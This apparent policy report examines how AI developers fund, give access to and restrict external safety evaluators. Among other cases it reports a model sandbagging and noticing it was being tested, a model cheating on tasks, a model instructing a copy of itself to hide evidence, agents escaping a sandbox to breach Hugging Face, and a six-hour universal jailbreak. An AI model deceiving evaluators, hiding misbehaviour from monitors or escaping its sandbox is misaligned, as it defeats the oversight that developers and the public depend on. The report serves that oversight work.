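*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to embed the evaluators. At least some of Anthropic's billion is therefore payment to a supplier. Accenture is investing its billion in its own business and presumably decides how to spend it. Its shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors saw evaluation as a promising line of work.

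Anthropic chose the evaluator, pays it and controls its access to the models, so it could weaken the arrangement by cutting spending or access unless the contract prevents this. A minimum payment and a long notice period would give Accenture some protection after a critical report. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for this kind of protection, namely funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping when their findings are unflattering. Anthropic said in September that many details of embedded evaluation were still undecided, and that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

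Stanciuc notes that in the same announcement Anthropic describes pooled or government funding as preferable to this way of paying for evaluation. In October Anthropic published its own criteria for independence, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial part of that test. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only about 0.3% of its income. But if most of the evaluation team's work came from Anthropic, losing the contract could close the team while hardly affecting Accenture. The team's financial independence may therefore depend on whether Accenture would keep paying the evaluators without Anthropic's business.

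#### What other business the companies do together

Accenture already had a commercial interest in Claude. In December 2025 the companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which Anthropic describes as a dedicated practice built around Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on the model. Accenture confirmed that the deal would last three years but would not discuss its financial terms (Szkutak, 2025, *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*). If the three years began with the announcement, the deal will overlap with the evaluation partnership for a little over two years.

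The two kinds of work can conflict, because the consulting practice does better when more businesses adopt Claude and the evaluators may find reasons for businesses to be cautious. On the day the partnership was announced, the AI Evaluator Forum published a condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer, which would seem to exclude Accenture.

Accenture would have a similar difficulty at OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) reports that Accenture had agreed a comparable deal with OpenAI a week earlier to train its IT workers on ChatGPT Enterprise and build the technology into its work.

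#### Whether other developers could use the evaluators

In principle, Accenture could offer its evaluators to any developer, since people trained to test Claude's safeguards could apply most of the same skills to Gemini. But they would not be allowed to use what they learned from Anthropic's confidential information, and a rival might hesitate to admit people who had recently worked inside Anthropic. OpenAI did not choose Accenture for its first embedded assessments. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may make it harder for individual evaluators to move quickly between competitors.

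Anthropic is working with SecureBio as well as Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It has also begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Since METR refuses company money, Anthropic contributes access and staff time instead. METR can apply the skills it gains to other developers' models, but it still has to raise money for salaries.

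### Other developers and the OpenAI Foundation

The other large developers have contributed mainly access, paid projects and public support. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter welcomes companies' calls for embedded evaluators and cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Microsoft also paid into the AI Safety Fund. None of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI appears to have promised an evaluator multi-year funding comparable in scale to the Accenture partnership.

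According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This should increase demand for evaluations. But a company could arguably keep this pledge by commissioning a few short tests, which would give evaluators more work but not the means to expand.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could afford to do much more. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to what it calls AI resilience. Evaluation could count as AI resilience, but the announcement included no specific sum for evaluators. Much of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so an evaluator it funded would still rely on money tied to the success of a company it might have to criticise.

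### How the forms of support compare

The table lists the main terms of each kind of support. Where the companies have not settled or published a term, the entry is the most likely reading of their statements.

| Support | Duration | Conditions | Who selects the recipient | Can the developer withdraw? | Can the evaluator use the capacity to test other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fees and credits | Usually one assessment | Payment does not depend on results; sample terms require approval to publish | OpenAI | Yes, by not hiring the assessor again | Skills carry over; credits do not, and sample terms restrict reuse of the work |
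| Access without payment, as for METR | Varies by agreement | Confidentiality and review before publication | The developer | Yes, by ending access | Yes, except for confidential information |
| Anthropic's 2024 programme | One project | The project must fit Anthropic's priorities | Anthropic | Yes, by making no further awards | Yes, if the evaluation works on other models |
| AI Safety Fund | One project | The project must fit the fund's call for proposals | The fund's administrator, with advisers | A company can stop contributing, but cannot cancel a grant alone | Yes |
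| Anthropic–Accenture partnership | Five years | Still under development in September 2026 | Anthropic chose Accenture | Probably, depending on the contract | Possibly, if other developers accept Accenture |

The AI Safety Fund gave evaluators the most protection against a single company changing its mind, but it was far smaller than the Accenture partnership, in which one developer has the most control. A larger fund of the same kind would partly address this problem, but a developer could still refuse to let a grantee test a model before its public release.

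## What access do evaluators need to test a model before release?

Even an evaluator with enough funding to pay its staff depends on the developer for access to an unreleased model. The developer also decides which version the evaluator tests, what information it receives about the model and how long it has. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the model, the information and the time as separate parts of access, because more of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator with only a week to test a model would have little time to study detailed records of how it was trained.

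Outside evaluators have usually had "black-box" access. They can send prompts to a model and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning, but they cannot see the internal computations behind them. This access is enough to answer only some questions about a model's risks.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Anyone can test a public model, as METR did with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. But safeguards can hide what the model can do, and usage limits can leave an evaluator with too few results to draw firm conclusions. An uninvited tester also risks losing access, because OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that show signs of malicious hacking, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Most importantly, the results come too late to help the developer decide whether to release the model.

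An evaluator needs an early version of a model to inform the decision whether to release it. Developers save checkpoints as they train a model, and an evaluator that tests one may find a danger while the developer can still delay the launch. But the developer may keep changing the model after those tests. SecureBio tested two GPT-5.5 checkpoints that differed slightly from the version OpenAI released, and planned to repeat its tests on the released version.

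Even a nearly final checkpoint comes too late for some questions, because developers use new models internally, often long before the public can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

An evaluator also needs a version of the model with fewer safeguards to tell whether it is unable to help with something dangerous or is refusing to. The two layers to remove are external filters, which block prompts and answers, and refusals that the model learned in training. OpenAI switched off the biological filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, but the model still refused so often in one test that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions from it. US CAISI, which also tested the model's biological abilities, received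 a checkpoint with reduced refusals, so it was better able to judge what the model could do for somebody who got past its safeguards.

A model might "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, when it recognises a test. Reading the model's written reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it is doing this. OpenAI gave several evaluators of GPT-5 direct access to the model's reasoning, and said some cases of sandbagging or scheming might be impossible to spot without it.

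GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in any of one group of Apollo's tests. But in a related test that gave the model a reason to score badly, it expressed some awareness that it was being evaluated in 52% of samples, compared with none when it had no such reason. Apollo therefore could not tell how far the good result reflected how the model would behave outside a test.

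Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on their own data, helps evaluators estimate how dangerous it could become if somebody made a serious effort to bring out its abilities. Prompting alone may miss abilities that a little extra training would reveal. Access to fine-tuning is especially important when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves, since the developer is then releasing every version they could make from it.

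Some evaluators also want to see the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. These help to measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator that samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the evaluator could estimate how likely the model is to give a particular short answer without having to sample it.

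"White-box" access also lets evaluators examine the model's internal computations. This may reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger and that an evaluator would be unlikely to find by guessing prompts. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

Evaluators need internal documents to check the developer's practices. Prompting a model can't show whether a company monitors all the AI agents it uses, or what it does when one misbehaves. Documents can also show whether the company's own tests contradict the evaluator's. A developer may offer only an assurance, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it told METR that METR's findings did not conflict with OpenAI's internal results. With fuller access, the evaluator could check complete test reports and transcripts for mistakes.

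An evaluator may not know what relevant information it wasn't shown. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI asking, among other things, whether it had restricted any information in METR and Redwood's independent audit. The question is not evidence that OpenAI did so, but readers of an evaluation would also find it hard to tell whether information had been restricted.

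Evaluation reports have often omitted even the basic terms of access. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations from 2023 to 2025. On access and resources, 13 reports scored zero out of two and the other seven scored one. These scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so some evaluators may have had more access than they described.

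The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it in detail. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, checkpoints, a version without refusals, written reasoning | Basic facts about training, safeguards and internal tests |
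| 2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Also detailed descriptions of internal test methods and settings |
| 3 | Also full access to the model's internal computations and its filters | Also full internal reports, transcripts and details of the training data |

They consider level 2 clearly within developers' reach today, and level 1 the minimum the code requires. All three levels assume at least 20 business days for testing.

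### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had roughly level 1 access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because METR's list of what OpenAI supplied did not include fine-tuning or word probabilities. OpenAI also told METR about incidents involving the model inside the company, which is more than a basic package includes.

The railfree version reduced the risk that guardrails would hide the model's abilities. OpenAI's setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, helped because the software around a model can affect its performance. But none of this solved the problem that the model kept cheating.

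METR could not settle on one estimate of the model's time horizon because it had no satisfactory way to count the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures might underrate the model if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes would credit it with work it had not done. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks the cheating rate depends partly on how its tasks and prompts are worded.

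METR needed longer tasks with fewer loopholes, and time to run them, to get a reliable measurement of its own. Deeper access to the model would probably not have been enough. Without that measurement, METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores.

Access mattered more for judging whether OpenAI would notice a model with dangerous aims. The incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, since this suggested that the company would also detect something worse.

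This reassurance could disappear as models improve. If the next model appears to misbehave less, it may be better behaved, or it may have learned to hide its misbehaviour from the company's monitors. METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot distinguish between the two, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with it. METR considers it very reasonable for a developer to check that a report does not reveal its intellectual property. But OpenAI could also block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. Under such terms, deeper access can make an evaluator's conclusions better informed but also let the developer block more of them.

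### UK AISI and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, UK AISI had a working method for testing GPT-5.5's safeguards, but OpenAI did not supply a working copy of the final safeguards.

The safeguards mattered because the model was good at hacking. To test this, UK AISI had access to a checkpoint representative of the launch version and another with reduced refusals. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had not completed it. The simulation had no active defenders, so UK AISI thought the result might indicate an ability to attack small, poorly protected networks.

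UK AISI's specialists then attacked the safeguards. After six hours they had a universal jailbreak, a single method that got harmful answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI provided for the test. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response, but the version it gave UK AISI to check had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model on 23 April.

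OpenAI reports that its final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. This is useful evidence that the changes stopped known attacks, but it does not show how long UK AISI's specialists would have needed to find a new one. The first attack had taken only six hours to develop, so a basic retest might not have delayed the launch much.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards were good enough. The article acknowledged that they might be, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning suspicious accounts. Its main criticism was that OpenAI had no obligation to act on what evaluators told it. UK AISI could have finished its test with a working final version, but OpenAI would still have decided whether to release the model.

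### When an evaluator may publish

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 show in more detail how a developer can control publication, though METR's agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol may have differed.

One excerpt requires OpenAI's written approval before publication, and OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. This review is broader than the one METR described. A developer and an evaluator may well disagree about whether an interpretation of a test result is accurate.

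The same excerpt defines output as confidential if the model is not yet public on the proposed publication date. If an evaluator tests a model in April and the developer releases it in May, the released version's output would no longer be confidential under this definition after the release, but the evaluator would still need approval to publish.

But the definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of a model. The public normally never gets early checkpoints or versions without safeguards, so their outputs would stay confidential after launch. This restriction is significant because those outputs are often the best evidence of what a model can do without its safeguards.

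Another excerpt allows noncommercial research publications to include results from the generally available version of a model without OpenAI's approval. An evaluator under those terms could repeat its tests after the launch and publish the results, though it would have to fund a second round and work with the public safeguards in place. To publish results from a version that was never released, it would need OpenAI's approval or would have to wait two years, and longer for anything still a trade secret.

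Under that excerpt, an evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts makes an exception for an evaluator that wants to warn the public or a regulator on its own initiative. So if an evaluator found a serious danger just before a launch and OpenAI disagreed, OpenAI could refuse permission to publish.

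### Why developers limit access

Developers have good security reasons for some of these limits. A version without refusals would help a criminal as readily as an evaluator, and a detailed report on a jailbreak explains how to carry it out. If UK AISI had published its attack on GPT-5.5 before OpenAI had fixed the safeguards, anyone could have used it.

Developers also limit access to protect trade secrets. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Even limited technical access can expose sensitive details. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator that works for several developers might also accidentally pass on one developer's information to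 another.

Testing also takes the developer's time. Its staff have to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A longer test may delay the release, and if the developer keeps improving the model during the test, the evaluator may end up testing an outdated version.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can deal with most of these problems using methods from other industries. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators work through an interface, give them accounts that expire, and appoint one person to coordinate the test. These measures also need staff, so they reduce the risk of leaks more than the burden on the company.

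Security and trade secrets justify controls on how an evaluator uses a model more than they justify a short test, because a second week with the same version under the same controls adds little to what the evaluator could leak. Tests are more often short because of the launch date, which the developer chooses, although a company that waits may fall behind a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves each company to weigh these considerations itself.

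### Planning from one launch to the next

Recent tests have been much shorter than the 20 business days that the EU code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, or six weekdays. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. UK AISI's lightest round of testing takes one to two weeks, so a week is barely enough to run existing tests and leaves almost no time to fix a faulty test, write a new one or follow up on a surprising result.

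Short tests at unpredictable times also make it hard for evaluators to decide how many people to hire. Suppose a test needs four specialists for a week. If three developers launch models in the same week, an evaluator needs 12 specialists to test them all, and may then have no such work for two months. An evaluator with a permanent staff of four would have to turn down two of the tests, while one with 12 would need other work for them between launches and money to pay them.

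Secrecy makes staffing harder to plan. METR tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, so colleagues on other projects may not know when those researchers will be busy. An evaluator that needs to recruit people for a test can tell applicants very little about it.

An evaluator may also lose access altogether. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice in a month. UK AISI had tested GPT-5.5 five months earlier, but its government funding and experience did not guarantee access to the next model.

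For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR assessed four companies over the same period, February to March, instead of waiting for a launch. The companies gave METR access to their internal models, shared non-public information, such as how they used those models themselves, and answered a questionnaire. METR could plan its work around dates it knew in advance and compare the companies at roughly the same time.

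Setting up the pilot took legal as well as technical work. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. A small evaluator might struggle to pay for that, especially if it had to negotiate new terms for every model. But some of the work could be reused, as OpenAI later updated its questionnaire answers for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

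The four companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have left without the public finding out. METR therefore had no guarantee that the work it had prepared for would go ahead. The right to leave quietly probably made it easier for companies to agree to a new kind of assessment. But it also let a company avoid an unfavourable report without explaining why, and readers could not tell whether a missing company had withdrawn or never joined.

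## What happens when evaluators work inside the companies?

Some risks come from how a company trains its models and uses them internally. Even long, well-planned testing from the outside is not enough to examine these risks, because evaluators need access to the company's systems, documents and staff. Embedded evaluation aims to provide that access by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) say in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators should have roughly the same access as the company's own staff who do similar risk assessments, or as its senior alignment researchers.

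### Why evaluators want to work inside

According to Apollo Research, a misaligned model might, for example, start a "rogue deployment", in which copies of the model run outside the company's control, or tamper with the training of its successor while only its developer is using it. A test just before release would come too late to prevent either.

Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. If a developer uses a second AI model to monitor its internal agents and flag suspicious behaviour, the protection depends on how many agents the monitor covers, how much it misses, and whether anyone reads and acts on its flags. An evaluator cannot learn any of this by prompting the model.

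Charnock and colleagues also expect on-site evaluators to follow up surprising results more easily, because they can look at further records or ask the people who built a system. They argue that working on site can be more secure than remote access, since the company can use physical controls to protect its most sensitive systems. But they also list as a drawback that evaluators in an office may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting and supervising evaluators, giving them a separate workspace, limiting what they take away, and requiring a cooling-off period before they work for a competitor.

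METR had already tried embedding staff in AI companies twice, on a small scale. In March 2026, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face.

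The March trial is good evidence for embedding, because it found real faults in a system that outsiders cannot normally reach. The investigation at OpenAI was less successful because METR and Redwood had limited access and too few people, even though they worked on site. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

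### The September pledges and the White House Accord

The Hugging Face breach also drew public attention to AI risk, and in September company heads began to promise much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei considered this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now".

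On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also pledged employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues describe Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, the heads of xAI and Microsoft, as signalling general support, which commits their companies to very little.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges objects that a bank supervisor has a regulator's authority, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This objection came a month before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, but it still applies because the arrangement is voluntary. METR's main power is to publish. Anthropic would probably be embarrassed to remove evaluators whose arrival it had announced, which gives METR some protection, though much less than a legal right to stay. By contrast, a company could have left METR's earlier four-company pilot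 without the public finding out.

Anthropic and OpenAI also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's pledge to partner with outside evaluators, as Anthropic describes it, is weaker than what Amodei and Altman promised, because companies could keep it without giving evaluators anything like an employee's access.

OpenAI presented its pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and so may be retreating from it.

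### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

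The absence of a veto was new. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of Anthropic's account of the risks from misaligned models, which it had agreed to write under older terms. Those terms let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it contained little independent evidence that Anthropic might have wanted to remove.

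### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research will send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives their aim as finding out whether models try to subvert the methods that align or control them or their successors. They will examine four claims, which Apollo had set out in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make all four with confidence if it is to continue developing frontier AI safely:

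1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming found no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Nobody can fully verify that a model never attempted subversion, because a single unnoticed attempt would make the claim false. The claim's credibility therefore depends on how well the company can detect subversive reasoning. If a model could plan without leaving readable traces, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence that it had never attempted subversion.

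Access to training checkpoints should help Apollo test the claim about incentives. In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' requests as they went through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. With a series of checkpoints, evaluators can look for when such a change begins and compare it with what the training was rewarding at the time.

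METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It will choose its own priorities within that run. It can sample checkpoints and study records of what the model did in training and what the monitors flagged. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors.

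Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms of the four. Transluce's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, and they can run some of their own tests.

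Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and notes that The Information reported OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is the least like an independent assessment.

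The table compares these arrangements with METR's at Anthropic. Dashes mark missing information.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | – | A team approved by OpenAI | Interpretability researchers |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | – | Six weeks; a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | – |
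| Scope | Risk assessments of models and safety practices | Subversion by models in training, tests and internal use | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; monitors later | Quality of internal alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Systems visible | Internal tools | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring records | A few models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Models' internal workings |
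| Conversations with employees | Interviews with researchers for the November assessment | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | – | – | Reports findings to OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction rights | Non-public information; METR may disclose redactions and their importance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | – |
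| Disputes | – | OpenAI's protocol | OpenAI's protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | OpenAI's protocol |
| Cooling-off periods | – | OpenAI's protocol | OpenAI's protocol | OpenAI's protocol | OpenAI's protocol |

Cooling-off periods matter particularly for METR, which has agreed to work inside two direct competitors. Anthropic will not want METR staff who have studied its research methods to work at OpenAI a month later. METR may therefore need a separate team for each company, which would limit how much its experience at one could help its work at the other.

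Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments cover at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, model alignment, and the security controls and permissions that restrict what agents can do. OpenAI's pilots mostly concern alignment and monitoring. None of them focuses on security controls, even though OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, which led to the Hugging Face breach.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

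METR published the first major result of its deeper access to Anthropic on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment is an imperfect test of embedding because METR's access for this work ran from 12 August to 29 October, and only the last two weeks came after Anthropic announced the embedded team. But it is the best evidence so far of what an evaluator can learn from such access and how much of that the public gets to see.

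METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research accounted for most of the increase. The team was not unanimous. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

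Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and talked to researchers who could explain them. METR also learned when models had become available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

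METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2x, and the company thought a figure above 2x was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

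An outside evaluator could not have discovered this difference. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's redaction rights did not stop METR from publishing either criticism.

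#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which showed readers roughly where the public argument was incomplete. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

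Readers of the published benchmark analysis had to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. In METR's main analysis, scores on an index of many benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only these figures could not tell whether the rate had risen slightly or nearly tripled. METR's overall judgement that progress had sped up about twofold also drew on evidence that the public cannot see, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

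Publishing everything would probably not have settled the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But this is also a good reason to let more people examine it. Readers can rely less comfortably on METR's account when the evidence is ambiguous, because another group of experts might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. This concern is reasonable for safety as well as business, since helping competitors accelerate would undermine Amodei's call to slow down. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from the redactions, so outsiders cannot easily tell which ones were needed for safety.

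Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can then compare them with the redacted version and object if OpenAI has removed too much. This is only a partial solution, because the foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. A government body or a second evaluator would be a more independent check.

METR's October and November publications also show how deeper access can lead to more redactions. Anthropic could have blocked the October review but redacted nothing. In November, it removed most of the key evidence from a much more informative assessment. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare evaluators' freedom, because a company has little to remove when an evaluator has learned very little.

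### How the arrangements compare with the evaluators' own standards

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, within days of the pledges. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or other evaluators, so they have an interest in companies accepting the letter's terms.

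The letter calls for five minimum conditions. Companies should use independent evaluators who keep full editorial control, and should embed several organisations with different kinds of expertise. They should allow evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms, with only narrow redactions. They should not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering conclusions. They should give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

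Anthropic appears to come closer than OpenAI to meeting the condition on access. It has promised METR ongoing, employee-like access, but it could decline METR's requests during the November assessment, which suggests that METR's access was still narrower than a senior employee's. OpenAI has given its evaluators access for particular tasks. Transluce can ask for more during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

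OpenAI meets the condition of using different organisations at least as well as Anthropic does. It chose four organisations that use different methods, and three of them will examine related questions about alignment. If OpenAI's own tests have missed some form of deception, Apollo or METR might find it in training records, and Transluce might find the weakness in the tests. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

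The two companies are harder to tell apart on publication. METR, Apollo and Transluce can all explain how redactions affect their conclusions, and Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds that OpenAI's tests fail only on an internal model, it can tell the board committee but not the public. The letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property, security and public safety, but a ban on a whole class of results is much broader. The ban is also awkward for a form of evaluation meant mainly to reveal risks before release.

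Neither company appears to give evaluators much protection from retaliation, and a company could retaliate simply by not inviting them back. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so they may be negotiating that assessment just as Transluce decides how critical its first report should be. Transluce is not accepting payment for the pilot, so it risks losing access rather than a fee.

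Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers is harder to reconcile with the letter's condition on independence than METR's or Transluce's work is. For this pilot, Transluce accepts only computing, equipment and workspace.

#### Apollo's principles

The principles Apollo Research published on 30 September are narrower than the letter because they cover only the risk from scheming models. Under these principles, evaluators should have enough access and some influence on the company's decisions, and they should test specific safety claims and report the results publicly.

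Apollo's own pilot follows this design closely, since OpenAI agreed to have Apollo assess the four claims. METR's work on the training run and Transluce's review of alignment tests are less tied to a list of claims, but their results could support or weaken the same safety cases. Anthropic's broader arrangement lets METR examine a wide range of risks, but without agreed claims it may be harder to say what result would count as a failure.

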